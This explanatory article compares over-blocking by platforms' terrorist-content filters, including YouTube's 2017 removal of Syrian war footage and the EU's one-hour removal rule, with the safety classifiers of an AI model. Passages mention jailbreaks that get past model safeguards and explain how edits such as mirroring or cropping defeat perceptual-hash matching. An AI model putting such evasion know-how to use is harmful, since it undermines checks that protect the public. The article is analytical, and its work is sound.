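# The costs of over-blocking: what terrorist-content filters teach about safety classifiers for AI models

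## What over-blocking is and how it is counted

Over-blocking means blocking, removing or refusing material or requests that a rule was not meant to stop. A spam filter over-blocks when it sends a job offer to the junk folder. Social media companies over-block when their filters for terrorist propaganda take down news footage, and AI developers do so when their safety classifiers block legitimate requests from students and doctors. Hardly anyone thinks these errors can be eliminated, but people disagree about how many to accept and who should bear the harm.

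In August 2017 YouTube removed some videos belonging to Airwars, a group that documents civilian casualties of air strikes in Iraq and Syria. Most showed air strikes, and Scripps News reported that the footage had come from the US military. YouTube had just announced a machine-learning system for finding extremist videos. According to Middle East Eye's *YouTube AI deletes war crime videos as 'extremist material'*, some of the same footage stayed up on US Central Command's page. YouTube later restored the Airwars copies with an adults-only rating.

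Nearly nine years later, an anonymous tester gave Claude Fable 5, an AI model from the American company Anthropic, a standard high-school question on natural selection. It described a giraffe population in which a change in the environment favours the tallest. A safety classifier, which is separate from the main model and automatically checks requests and outputs, blocked the question. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* (2026) gives it as one of seven examples of harmless questions that the classifier blocked.

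Both incidents involved systems with the same basic design. A classifier is a program trained on labelled examples to score how closely each new item resembles the forbidden kind. The operator chooses a threshold, and any score above it triggers an automatic action. At YouTube in 2017, that action was a flag. A spokeswoman told Middle East Eye that trained reviewers then decided what to remove. With Fable 5, the automatic action is the block itself, and no reviewer checks it first.

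YouTube and Facebook have run terrorist-content filters for about a decade, and journalists, archivists and human rights groups have documented many of the filters' mistaken removals. Much less has been documented about over-blocking in AI models, which is the main reason to look at the older filters. The comparison is limited because a filter can only slow the spread of a propaganda video that already exists, whereas an AI model's answer may give someone an ability they did not have before. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) justifies strict blocking on the grounds that the model could offer a would-be maker of biological weapons help that was available nowhere else.

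### The arithmetic of a filter

Suppose a platform receives 1,000 videos, of which 10 are terrorist propaganda. The base rate, the share of all items that are harmful before filtering, is 1%. A filter flags 9 of the 10 propaganda videos and 20 of the other 990.

Those 20 are false positives, or wrongful blocks: legitimate items that the filter treats as harmful. The one propaganda video that the filter lets through is a false negative, or miss. Recall is the share of harmful items that the filter catches, here 9 out of 10, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate items that the filter wrongly blocks, here 20 out of 990, or about 2%. Precision is the share of blocked items that are harmful. The filter blocked 29 videos and 9 of them were propaganda, so precision is about 31%.

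The false positive rate and precision give opposite impressions of the same 20 mistakes. The filter blocks only 2% of legitimate videos, which sounds tolerable, but more than two-thirds of the videos it blocks are legitimate. This is because of the base rate: legitimate videos outnumber propaganda by 99 to 1, so even a small error rate on them produces more wrongly blocked videos than correctly blocked ones. If 100 of the 1,000 videos were propaganda, a filter with the same recall and false positive rate would catch 90 and wrongly flag about 18, and its precision would be 83%.

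Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is of little use when harmful items are rare. The filter in the example is right 97.9% of the time, but a filter that never flagged anything would be right 99% of the time.

The rows below show what happens when the operator moves the threshold. The middle row repeats the example, and the other two are also invented.

| Threshold | Propaganda caught (of 10) | Legitimate videos flagged (of 990) | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
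|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 6 | 3 | 60% | 0.3% | 67% |
| Middle | 9 | 20 | 90% | 2.0% | 31% |
| Low | 10 | 90 | 100% | 9.1% | 10% |

Lowering the threshold can never reduce recall or the false positive rate, because everything that scored above the old threshold still scores above the new one. Precision usually falls, though it need not fall at every step. The base rate stays the same because it depends only on the videos. The number of wrongful blocks per extra catch also rises. Moving from the high threshold to the middle one catches three more propaganda videos and adds 17 wrongful blocks, while moving from the middle to the low one catches one more and adds 70.

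Moving the threshold only trades one kind of error for the other. To reduce both, an operator needs a classifier that separates harmful from harmless items better, and retraining does not guarantee that. In June 2026 researchers at Amazon reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and Anthropic trained a new classifier in response. The new classifier stopped the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, as Anthropic acknowledges in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

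### What the published figures measure

Outsiders can rarely fill in a table like the one above for a real filter. As of 2019, no major social media company published its error rate, according to Al Jaloud, Al Khatib and colleagues, who were writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Syrian Archive and Witness, three groups that work on digital rights and human rights documentation. The companies did publish other numbers that are easy to mistake for error rates.

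When YouTube announced its machine-learning system, it said that over 75% of the videos it had removed for violent extremism in the previous month had come down before any person flagged them. This figure measures how often machines found the removed videos before users did, so it could be just as high if a third of the removals were mistakes. *YouTube Is Using Machine Learning to Combat Terror Content* (Huddleston, 2017) nonetheless presented it as evidence of progress. Facebook's figure for late 2018, 99.5% of removed terrorist content found before users reported it, has the same limitation.

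At launch, Anthropic stated that Fable 5's safeguards triggered, on average, in less than 5% of sessions. This figure counts every trigger, justified or not, as a share of all sessions, including those that never involve biology or computer security. The nearest equivalent in the invented example is the 29 flagged videos out of 1,000, or 2.9%. A reader could not tell from that percentage alone that 20 of the 29 were flagged wrongly.

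Measuring a real false positive rate requires a set of items known to be harmless, and the result depends on what is in the set. The anonymous tester used 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard collection of exam questions for testing AI models, and Fable 5's classifier blocked 43 of them, or 36%. It blocked all 15 of the high-school biology questions and none of the 45 in mathematics, philosophy and econometrics. With only 15 questions per subject, the rates for each subject are rough, but the differences between them are too large to be chance. A different mix of subjects could have produced almost any overall figure. So the 36% does not contradict Anthropic's "less than 5%", and neither figure is much use for predicting how often a particular user, such as a biology teacher or an accountant, would be wrongly blocked.

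### Three problems with one name

A count of wrongful blocks also leaves out why they happened. People use "over-blocking" for classifier mistakes, rules that cover too much, and harmless items that an operator blocks on purpose. A remedy for one of these may not reduce the others.

Some over-blocking happens when a person or a machine misapplies a sound rule. In 2017 Facebook removed a group called "Independence for Chechnya!" under its ban on terrorist organisations, although its own training manuals listed the Chechen Republic of Iskeria, the state whose independence the group advocated, as "not violating". Facebook said it had made an error. Middle East Eye's *YouTube admits 'wrong call' over deletion of Syrian war crime videos* reports that YouTube made a similar admission that August about several of the Syrian war videos, which it put back online. Better training examples, better-informed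 reviewers and a quick way to restore wrongly removed material all help with errors like these.

Training can improve a classifier only so much, however. Juniper Downs, then YouTube's director of public policy, pointed out in The Intercept's *YouTube and Facebook Are Removing Evidence of Atrocities* (2017) that a clip of a terrorist attack may be news reporting when a journalist uploads it and glorification when somebody else does. If the difference lies in who posted the clip and why, a classifier that analyses only the clip cannot detect it.

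Over-blocking can also result from rules that cover too much. Facebook told its moderators to remove most images showing the faces of known terrorist leaders. In 2017 it took down a picture that a prominent Emirati journalist had posted of Hassan Nasrallah, the leader of Hezbollah, with a rainbow Pride flag laid over him. According to Al Jaloud and colleagues, the picture was a comment on Hezbollah's popularity with part of the political left despite the group's lack of support for gay rights. A moderator who deleted it was following instructions. Enforcing the rule more accurately would have removed more satirical pictures, so the rule itself has to be changed.

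Anthropic did roughly this with its biology classifier in the summer of 2026. It rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the rules that separate allowed from blocked content, to specify in detail which harmless uses are allowed. After consulting internal and external experts, it produced new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's own tests, this cut biology-related fallbacks, in which the system passes a flagged request to a less capable model, by about 85%. The company attributes the drop to fewer harmless requests triggering the classifier, but the figure counts all such fallbacks, so it is not the fall in the false positive rate.

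An operator may also over-block deliberately, by blocking a class of requests it knows is probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic calls this a safety margin and says openly that it sets its classifiers to trigger on requests "that we know are likely benign". The margin is meant to protect against jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's safeguards. Many jailbreaks open up only one specific behaviour. If the classifier also blocks a wide range of harmless requests close to the dangerous ones, such a jailbreak is likely to open up only something harmless, which is of no value to an attacker. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, described the approach as "deliberately more conservative" in Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

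Appeals do little to reverse blocks that the operator intended. A more accurate classifier may make a narrower margin practical, but someone still has to decide to narrow it and accept any added risk. Without narrowing the margin, the operator can answer blocked requests with a weaker model or relax the block for people whose identity and purpose it has checked.

It is not always clear whether a block is a mistake or the intended result of a policy. The giraffe question looks like a mistake, and the anonymous tester described the pattern as a "mis-fire". But Anthropic had announced at launch that most requests related to biology and chemistry would go to another model for the time being. The classifier correctly applied that policy, which Anthropic had made very broad as a precaution. Anthropic also uses the term "false positive" inconsistently. It defines false positives as cases in which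 a classifier fires on content outside its scope, then a few paragraphs later applies the term to harmless requests inside the safety margin, where the classifier is supposed to fire. The distinction hardly matters to users. A legitimate request that is blocked is a false positive whether or not the operator planned the block, and a count that excluded planned blocks would miss most of those that biology students encountered in June 2026.

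### From propaganda filters to AI models

Platforms had long relied on users to report bad posts, but the volume of Islamic State material from 2014 onwards made that harder. Human Rights Watch's *Video Unavailable* (2020) describes how Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube committed in December 2016 to a shared database of digital fingerprints of terrorist images and videos, so that each company could recognise files another had already identified. Pressure on platforms grew over the following months, as the British prime minister, Theresa May, said they gave terrorists "safe spaces" and advertisers left YouTube after their advertisements appeared beside violent videos. YouTube, which was receiving more than 400 hours of video a minute, turned to machine learning in August 2017, and the removals of Syrian war footage followed almost at once. Governments pressed harder for fast removal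 after a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019 and livestreamed the attack. A year later, in response to the Covid-19 pandemic, YouTube began letting automated systems take down some content without human review.

AI developers adopted the same kind of tool to prevent a model's answers from helping someone carry out an attack. Anthropic had used classifiers on earlier models to block a narrow set of requests related to biological weapons. With Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026, it extended them to cybersecurity, most of biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means training a competing model on another model's answers. It narrowed the biology classifier in August. By September, according to an Anthropic help page, biology was among the categories with the lowest false positive rates. A classifier can have a low false positive rate by the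 company's definition and still block a good deal of science. When Anthropic announced the August change, it still counted virology, toxicology and molecular design as dual use, meaning useful for both legitimate and harmful ends, and it deliberately kept sending professional requests in those fields to a weaker model.

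## How automated filters for terrorist content work

Suppose a university researcher uploads a six-minute video about Islamic State propaganda, and 40 seconds of it come from one of the group's own films. A large platform usually runs two automated checks on the video. Hash matching compares it with files already identified as terrorist content, and a machine-learning classifier estimates how closely it resembles such content. The platform then publishes the video, removes it or sends it to a human reviewer. A removal can also count against the researcher's account. The details vary by platform.

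### Fingerprints and the shared database

Hash-matching software turns a video into a hash, a string of digits that serves as the file's fingerprint. It then looks for the same string, or a very similar one, on a list of hashes of known terrorist files. The result is either a match or no match.

An exact hash changes completely if anyone alters the file at all. Different files almost never match by accident, but re-saving a video at a lower quality is enough to avoid detection. Platforms therefore also use perceptual hashes, which record roughly what a picture looks like. One simple method shrinks a frame to a grid of grey cells, eight rows of nine, and compares each cell with the one to its right. It writes 1 if the left-hand cell is brighter and 0 if it is not. The eight comparisons in each of the eight rows produce a 64-digit fingerprint.

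Compressing the video or fading its colours changes few of those comparisons. The software therefore counts the digits that differ between two fingerprints and reports a match if there are, say, ten or fewer. Two unrelated pictures would differ on about 32. The limit works like a classifier's threshold. A higher limit catches more altered copies but also more pictures that merely look similar.

Mirroring the picture, cropping it, adding a thick border or filming it off a screen at an angle can change enough comparisons at once to push a copy past the limit. A platform can add hashes of mirrored and cropped versions to its list, but it has to anticipate each edit or wait until somebody finds an example. A newly made propaganda film has no hash on the list until somebody identifies it.

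A hash of the researcher's whole six-minute video would match nothing, because all but a 40-second extract is original. Software that hashes individual frames could still find the extract. Platforms have good reason to look for extracts, because a propagandist can hide a forbidden clip inside a longer video, but the same search also finds documentaries, lectures and news reports that quote the clip.

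The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry body, runs the shared database that Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube agreed to create in 2016. Any member can add hashes, so a small platform can block a film that none of its staff has seen. The database held about 300,000 hashes in July 2020, and GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2024* reports that the number of distinct items rose that year. According to GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026), a record seven companies joined in 2025, among them TikTok, Snap, Roblox and the AI developer Anthropic. A larger database used by more companies can stop more propaganda, but its size does not show how many of its entries are wrong.

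A wrong entry by one company can cause others to block the same material. For example, a moderator might mistake a documentary for propaganda and add its hash to the shared database. The other companies can't reconstruct the film from the hash, so they can't check the moderator's judgement until a user uploads a matching copy to their own service. If they block matches automatically, they repeat the mistake without anyone reviewing the documentary again. The film-maker may persuade the first company to restore it and still find it blocked elsewhere, unless that company also withdraws the hash. Outsiders may also mistake the removals for independent judgements by several companies, although they all follow from one moderator's decision.

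A shared list of terrorist content can also lead to wrongful blocks when every entry on it is correct. For example, a researcher's video might include part of an Islamic State film that belongs on the list. The software correctly detects the clip, but the platform makes an error if it treats the match as proof that the researcher is spreading propaganda.

### Scoring what is new

The classifier handles material that isn't on any list. It may use a video's frames, soundtrack and accompanying text to produce a score. It learns from videos that people have labelled as terrorist or harmless, and it can pick up on any feature that separates the two groups, such as a flag, a type of weapon, an editing style or a song, even if that feature doesn't by itself make a video propaganda.

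A classifier trained on many propaganda films with nasheeds, or Islamic chants, and few ordinary videos with them could easily score a religious song too high. In *Regulating online terrorist content* (January 2026), a report by the European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), officials also said they found it hard to assess Arabic text and audio, including the nasheeds that some groups use to spread propaganda. FRA interviewed 62 officials, company employees and outside experts for the report. It does not present the interviews as representative, and some of the companies with the most relevant experience refused to take part.

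A classifier is likely to score propaganda too low when it differs from the training examples. More than half of the officials FRA interviewed found non-jihadist material harder to assess, and one company expert found it harder to detect and to judge. Right-wing extremists often use memes, jargon and apparent jokes, and many have no connection to a named organisation. Training on more jihadist films would do little to help a classifier recognise such posts. A classifier also learns to repeat moderators' mistakes if engineers use wrongly removed videos as training examples of terrorist content.

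Neither a hash nor a score based on the video reveals who posted it or why. A platform can add information about the account, such as its age, followers and earlier removals, but this is weak evidence of why the uploader posted the new video. An eyewitness who opens an account to post footage of an attack may look much like a propagandist replacing an account that was just removed. Using earlier removals also compounds errors, because one wrongful removal raises the score of the account's next video.

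### Removal, review and strikes

A platform can use two thresholds to turn scores into actions. It might remove anything that scores above 0.95, send anything between 0.60 and 0.95 to a reviewer, and publish the rest. If the researcher's video scores 0.90, it goes to a reviewer, who can read the title, listen to the commentary and see that the account belongs to a university, none of which a hash match would show.

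Human review is expensive. Suppose a platform receives 500,000 videos a day and sends 1% of them to reviewers. At three minutes each, those 5,000 videos take 250 hours, or about 31 eight-hour shifts. If the platform lowers the threshold for review and the share rises to 3%, it needs about 94 shifts. When a platform has too few reviewers, it has to leave unchecked videos up, hold them back or act on the filter's result without review, as YouTube did for some content in 2020.

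Three minutes may also be too short to follow an argument in an unfamiliar dialect. FRA found that platforms increasingly rely on automated tools despite persistent doubts about their reliability, and that human review does not always make up for their shortcomings, partly because reviewers face time pressure, lack language skills and work in poor conditions. So when a company says that people check what its filter flags, it matters how long they have and which languages they know. Most of the officials who issue removal orders told FRA that automated tools could not replace human judgement in their own work.

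Many platforms record a strike against an account when they remove something it posted. Under YouTube's long-standing rule, three strikes within 90 days can close a channel, which takes down all its videos, including those that raised no concern. The rule is meant to stop persistent offenders, but it also heavily affects people who legitimately post a lot of sensitive material.

Suppose a filter wrongly removes 2% of legitimate videos, each removal brings a strike, and the errors are independent. Someone who posts five videos in 90 days has about a 1 in 13,000 chance of collecting three wrongful strikes. For an archive that posts 200 in the same period, the chance is about 76%. Real errors are not independent, and an archive of war footage would probably have an error rate well above 2%, because so much of its material resembles terrorist content. The archive could not then estimate its own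 risk from the platform-wide figure of 2%.

### An hour to comply

Platforms design these steps themselves, but in the European Union the law affects how cautious they are. Regulation 2021/784, which has applied since June 2022, allows national authorities to order a hosting provider to remove terrorist content, or block access to it across the EU, within one hour of receiving the order. It covers content available to the public but not private messages.

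Security is a serious reason to remove terrorist content quickly. The livestream of the Christchurch mosque attacks spread across social media, and FRA notes that the attacks have inspired numerous others. If the copies of a clip double every 20 minutes, one copy becomes eight in an hour and 512 in three hours, so a filter or an official who acts early has far less to find and remove. Experts in every group FRA interviewed, including civil society and academia, accepted that platforms should quickly take down attack footage and attackers' manifestos.

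The threat has not gone away either. Europol, the EU's police agency, counted 58 terrorist attacks in the EU in 2024, 24 of them jihadist, according to FRA. *In Their Eyes* (Lecerf, Vlagyimirova and colleagues, 2026) examined 41 official reports from security services in 23 EU countries and found the threat persistent and broadly stable. It also describes a decentralised right-wing online scene, parts of which help with recruitment and mobilisation offline. GIFCT has a procedure for coordinating companies' responses to violent attacks that have an online element. It activated this procedure 14 times in 2025, up from seven in 2024.

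The case for a one-hour deadline is much weaker for a two-year-old recruitment video that few people watch, but the same deadline applies. Several of FRA's interviewees doubted that all terrorist content was equally urgent, and some officials said they would accept removal within 24 hours. Experts outside government said that authorities sometimes collect material and send a batch of orders, which leaves a company one hour to comply with all of them.

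Much of the delay comes before the authority issues a removal order. *Evaluation of Implementation Act on the Regulation on Terrorist Content Online* (2026), which the consultancy Ecorys wrote for the Dutch government research centre WODC, found that legal assessment, paperwork and checks with the police to avoid disrupting investigations took considerable time in the Netherlands. The content could stay online during that time. The one-hour limit therefore speeds up only the last stage, when a company might notice that the authority has made a mistake.

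A company that thinks the content is legitimate must still remove it within the hour. It may delay if the order contains a manifest error or if technical problems prevent removal. It must keep a copy for six months and can contest the order after removing the content. Some of the large companies FRA interviewed try to assess the content first, but they often have to remove it before the authority has answered their questions. One said it always removes content first and reviews it later.

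The regulation allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover for systematic or persistent failure to meet the deadline. An employee of a hosting company told FRA that the prospect of a fine would make smaller providers enforce more strictly, on the principle of "better safe than sorry". Small firms also find it hardest to have someone on duty day and night. FRA quotes a company expert who thought one- or two-person start-ups were very unlikely to meet a deadline shorter than 24 hours.

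Officials issue removal orders, which play no direct part in automated filtering. But if a company receives two within 12 months, an authority may designate it as "exposed to terrorist content", and it must then take "specific measures" to protect its service. These can include technical tools for finding and removing content. The regulation does not allow an authority to require automation, and it calls for human oversight where companies use technical measures. Even so, a large platform that has to show results will struggle to do so manually.

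The prospect of designation can affect a filter before any order arrives. A company lowers its risk by removing anything an official might later object to. A propaganda film it leaves up might count towards the two orders, but mistakenly deleting the researcher's lecture never does. FRA concluded that this could lead companies to remove legitimate content in advance, and that companies already under specific measures might adopt even more restrictive policies. The interviews make this effect plausible but don't show how large it is. When FRA conducted them in the second half of 2024, almost nobody had experience of specific measures, and the Dutch authority had not imposed any by mid-2026.

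### An exemption that depends on purpose

The researcher's video should be safe under the regulation. Article 1(3) says that material published for education, journalism, art or research, or to prevent or counter terrorism, is not terrorist content. It also protects controversial opinions in public debate. Someone has to assess whether the material really serves one of these purposes.

A program that examines only the file cannot make that assessment, for the reason Juniper Downs gave in 2017. If an Islamic State supporter and a museum upload exactly the same clip, the program must give both the same score, so any threshold will block both or allow both.

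Commentary or a title gives a classifier context, but propagandists can add them too. Some of FRA's interviewees described people who present terrorist material as journalism or education to get it past moderators, and officials pointed out that terrorist organisations run their own media outlets. If a platform trusted everything labelled as news, propagandists could easily post their material under that label.

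Trusting only familiar institutions puts lesser-known sources at a disadvantage. One official told FRA, "Educational platforms, we don't touch them, if we know them." Another described a video that would plainly have counted as terrorist content if a university had not posted it for teaching. A freelance reporter or a volunteer archivist may have just as good a reason to post the same footage, but not a name that an official or a reviewer recognises.

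Most of the officials FRA interviewed wanted a clearer definition of terrorist content, and some said authorities still lacked a shared view of what it covered. The definition covers incitement to terrorism, including indirect incitement by glorifying terrorist acts, and glorification depends partly on what the speaker intended. If trained officials would label the same video differently, the labels used to train a classifier will contain the same disagreements.

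Some of the outside experts suggested a much narrower rule that would ban certain images, such as beheadings, whatever their context. Machines could apply this rule more consistently, and it would not affect most political speech, but it would also ban news reports that showed the images. A rule that protected such legitimate uses would need someone to judge them.

FRA's interviewees had so far seen few cases in which an authority had to decide whether the exemption applied. One outside expert attributed this to authorities' limited staff and their focus on obvious propaganda. In several member states an authority may consult a body that protects media independence before issuing an order, but no country requires this.

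### What the first evaluations found

The European Commission's evaluation of the regulation (COM(2026) 643 of 26 November 2026, listed in InfoEUROPA's *Evaluación Reglamento sobre contenidos terroristas en línea*, 2026) gives an idea of how authorities use their powers. Between July 2023 and October 2026, member states issued more than 3,400 removal orders and made almost 190,000 referrals, or about 56 referrals for every order, according to The Brussels Times' *EU enforces 3,400 orders to remove terrorist content in crackdown on extremism* (2026). A referral is a notice to a company that a piece of content may break the company's own rules, and the company decides what to do about it.

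Most official requests therefore carry no one-hour deadline, which gives companies time to review the content. Many of the officials FRA interviewed preferred referrals because they were quicker to prepare and usually worked within a day. But referrals lack the regulation's safeguards. The authority does not have to give reasons for a referral or include referrals in its annual report under the regulation. Interviewees worried that some companies would remove whatever an authority referred without properly assessing it, because a binding order might follow.

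A case outside the regulation shows why that assessment matters. London's Metropolitan Police referred drill music, a style of rap, to Meta as a threat of violence, and Meta removed it. In 2022 the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, reversed the removal. It found too little evidence of a credible threat and said Meta should have given more weight to the music's artistic nature. Several of FRA's interviewees expected similar difficulties with terrorist content.

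As of April 2025, companies had taken content down after 92% of orders. This figure measures compliance, and would be just as high if some of the orders were mistaken. According to Al Bayan's *المفوضية الأوروبية* (2026), the Commission concluded that the rules had been effective in limiting terrorism and extremism online. The Dutch evaluators were more cautious. They found that orders reliably removed the items they named, but nobody had measured the amount of terrorist content beforehand, so they could not tell whether the total had fallen. Material also moved to other platforms and into private channels. The evaluators considered it plausible that the law made some terrorist content less visible, but could not determine whether it had improved national security.

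The Dutch findings on over-blocking are the most reassuring available. The Dutch authority issued about 330 orders in 2024 and 2025, roughly a fifth of the EU total, and companies obeyed almost all of them on time. Its staff searched for content by hand, usually had several people assess each item and explicitly considered freedom of expression. About three-quarters of what they flagged never led to an order, either because it did not clearly meet the legal definition or because it had already disappeared. WODC's evaluators found no sign that the authority systematically removed lawful content. They added that nobody had appealed against an order, so no court had reviewed the authority's decisions.

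This is consistent with FRA's concern about over-removal. The Dutch evaluators assessed a small public body that makes a few hundred decisions a year, while FRA's warnings about automation concern companies that handle vastly more content and can remove it without an order. Careful officials can keep wrongful orders rare even if the platforms' own filters keep making mistakes. The Dutch authority may also come to work more like the platforms. The evaluators called manual searching its main bottleneck, urged it to adopt automated detection, and recommended giving it structured access to Europol's hash lists. If it uses these tools only to find content and its staff still assess every item, the present safeguards can stay in place, though the same reviewers will have more to assess.

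In February 2026 the European Commission said it would consider revising the regulation based on its evaluation. FRA has proposed that a company with a well-founded doubt about an order should be able to challenge it before removing the content. Under this proposal, the researcher's platform could leave the video up while it explained the purpose of the 40 seconds to the authority.

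## The war-crimes evidence that filters removed, and efforts to preserve it

In the summer of 2017, YouTube removed videos that Syrians had filmed of their country's war, and the people who filmed them had no chance to explain them first. The operators of the Shaam News Network opened their YouTube channel one day in July and found a message saying it no longer existed.

By then YouTube hosted about four million videos connected with the war, according to an estimate by Keith Hiatt of Benetech, a technology non-profit, cited in Benton Institute's *Erasing History*. Independent media in Syria had broken down, so residents uploaded phone footage of protests, air raids and rescues. YouTube was free, had tools for editing and translation, and could be used in the field. Larger organisations downloaded copies of the footage they used, but many journalists and small groups had nowhere else to keep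 theirs.

### YouTube in the summer of 2017

Google, YouTube's owner, announced in June 2017 that it was using machine learning to detect extremist material. Kayyali and Althaibani's *Vital Human Rights Evidence in Syria is Disappearing from YouTube* reports that in July the human rights group Witness began hearing from its partners about removals, and that the number then grew quickly.

YouTube probably closed far fewer Syria-related channels than the 900 or so that several accounts say disappeared within days. The Intercept, for example, wrote that YouTube had shut down "900 groups and individuals" almost overnight. But in September, Hadi Al Khatib, co-founder of the Syrian Archive, told the Associated Press that his organisation had reviewed about 900 groups and individuals, and that some 180 channels had closed since June, which would be one in five. Arab News ran the agency's story as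 *History of Syria's war at risk as YouTube reins in content* (2017). Most likely 900 was the number of sources the Syrian Archive checked, and other accounts repeated it as the number of closures.

When YouTube closed a single channel, Shaam's, it took down nearly 400,000 videos with some 90 million views between them. YouTube reinstated the channel, closed it again and then reopened it. The Qasioun News Agency received strikes against its English, Kurdish and Arabic channels. It lost the Arabic channel, which had more than 6,000 videos, until it won an appeal. YouTube had cited one Qasioun video for "spreading violence", but a manager at the agency said it simply showed fighting between government forces and the opposition.

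Eliot Higgins, the founder of the investigative group Bellingcat, described the effect of YouTube's three-strikes rule in ITPro's *YouTube wrongly removes Syria conflict videos*: "a few videos get wrongly flagged and a whole channel is deleted". The classifier also scanned old uploads, so an archive that had posted nothing for months could collect three strikes in a day. Chris Woods, the director of Airwars, described receiving emails in quick succession about archived videos, with a warning that two more strikes would close the channel. Airwars temporarily lost about a dozen videos. According to The New York Times' *YouTube removes videos showing atrocities in Syria*, three were non-graphic Pentagon recordings of air strikes.

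Higgins received one warning about a video from 2013 and another about an edited video, not visible to the public, of Islamic State's murder of the journalist James Foley. Bellingcat also lost playlists in which it had sorted footage of the war, and restoring individual videos would not bring back the sorting. IBTimes UK's *YouTube 'deleted war crime evidence in Syria'* reported that Higgins told Sky News that organisations had used the playlists to share information about war crimes with investigators.

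YouTube removed two videos posted by the news site Middle East Eye and issued a strike for each. One appeared to show Egyptian soldiers killing prisoners outside any legal process, and the other was Islamic State drone footage of car-bomb attacks in Mosul. When the site appealed over the Egyptian video, YouTube replied that "further review" had confirmed the violation. YouTube also rejected every appeal over a video of Islamic State destroying the ancient city of Nimrud, although copies were easy to find elsewhere. It also removed a video posted by the American journalist Alexa O'Brien that had been evidence in the 2013 trial of Chelsea Manning, the soldier who leaked documents to WikiLeaks.

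The rejected appeals suggest that the classifier was not the only problem. If reviewers looked at the Egyptian video twice and still removed it, they were probably applying a rule that left too little room for news. YouTube told Middle East Eye that people made the decisions, but a spokeswoman told The New York Times that the technology might also remove videos and issue warnings automatically. Nobody outside the company could tell which removals a person had approved.

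The Violations Documentation Center, which Syrian human rights advocates set up in 2011, lost a YouTube channel with more than 32,000 videos. It regained access with the Syrian Archive's help, but Kayyali and Althaibani note that the channel stayed closed to the public. This may not have been because of the removal, since the Center had restricted access in 2014 after YouTube warned it about graphic content. The Center left YouTube. "We don't trust this platform anymore for keeping violations evidence," its director, Husam Alkatlaby, told the Associated Press. It planned to build its own storage, which few Syrian groups could afford.

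By mid-September the Syrian Archive, working with YouTube, had recovered about 20 channels and 400,000 videos, and another 150,000 videos were awaiting a decision. The Syria Justice and Accountability Centre (SJAC, 2017), which collects evidence for future trials, found that many significant videos were still missing. TRT World's *Activists accuse YouTube of destroying digital evidence of Syria war* reported that some channels were never restored, including one whose owner, Al Mutez Billah, had died and could not appeal.

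YouTube said its reviewers were right in the vast majority of cases and that it corrected mistakes quickly. It advised activists to describe what their videos showed and why they were posting them. This advice was reasonable for new uploads but of little use to a group with 400,000 old videos.

### What the footage is worth

On 15 August 2017, while Syrian channels were still disappearing, the International Criminal Court (ICC) issued an arrest warrant for Mahmoud al-Werfalli, a commander in an armed group in eastern Libya. Prosecutors accused him of killing 33 people, or ordering their deaths, in seven incidents in and around Benghazi. Human Rights Watch reports that the case rested largely on seven videos from social media, some of which al-Werfalli's own unit had posted. In one, a man shoots a kneeling prisoner. *Big Tech Can Help Bring War Criminals to Justice*, a 2020 Foreign Affairs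 essay reprinted in Majalla, argues that prosecutors would have had no case without the videos.

A platform that removed these videos would be applying its rules correctly, because the videos show murder and rules against graphic violence exist for such material. But videos that perpetrators post to frighten people are often the best evidence against them, because some show the killers' faces. Al Khatib told the Associated Press that taking such videos down would remove the evidence along with the graphic content. A platform can be right to hide a video that a court needs, provided that somebody keeps a copy.

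In al-Werfalli's case, ICC investigators were following the crimes as they happened and saved the videos in time. In most cases they start years later, because the court steps in only when national authorities cannot or will not act. The evidence was never tested at trial because gunmen killed al-Werfalli in Benghazi in March 2021.

A Swedish case did reach a verdict. Haisam Omar Sakhanh, a former Syrian rebel, had applied for asylum in Sweden, and in 2016 the authorities investigated him for hiding an earlier arrest in Italy. They came across a video that the New York Times had published in 2013. It showed a group of rebels, Sakhanh among them, shooting seven captured government soldiers in Idlib province in May 2012. He said that the soldiers had been sentenced to death after a lengthy trial.

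The prosecutor, Henrik Attorps, disproved this by working out the timing. He searched for Sakhanh's name and found YouTube videos of him in the battle before the killings. He obtained the exact upload times from YouTube, along with time-stamped Facebook posts in which Sakhanh's unit had announced its attack. At most 48 hours could have passed between the announcement and the shooting. Al Jaloud and colleagues put the time between capture and execution at 41 hours, which was too short for a lengthy trial. The court convicted Sakhanh of war crimes in 2017 and sentenced him to life in prison.

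The Intercept concluded that Attorps might well have failed if YouTube had removed the battle videos. But Facebook still had the data for the Facebook posts, even though the account they came from no longer existed. Losing evidence to removals worried Attorps as a prosecutor, but he admitted that "as a citizen, I'm a bit relieved", because such videos disturb viewers and serve as propaganda.

Posting an image can itself be part of a war crime. In 2019 a Dutch court convicted a man who had posed beside a corpse on a crucifix in Syria and put the photograph on Facebook, which the court treated as an outrage on the dead man's dignity. By 2020 Human Rights Watch knew of at least ten war-crimes convictions in Germany, Finland, the Netherlands and Sweden that involved videos or photographs from social media.

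Journalists and human rights groups use the same material, often before any prosecutor takes an interest. In April 2015 a media outlet linked to the Houthis, the armed group that controls northern Yemen, uploaded a video of objects drifting down on parachutes and exploding in mid-air. Human Rights Watch located the attack in the village of al-Shaaf by matching landmarks in the video to satellite images and terrain models. The parachutes and the pattern of explosions matched the manufacturer's videos of the CBU-105, an American cluster bomb. US policy barred buyers from using it in places where civilians normally live, such as al-Shaaf. In June 2016, partly because of this evidence, the United States suspended deliveries of the weapon to Saudi Arabia. Two months later the manufacturer said it would stop making the bomb.

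That video has since disappeared from YouTube. Trusting only established news organisations would not have protected it, because the uploader was the media arm of a party to the war.

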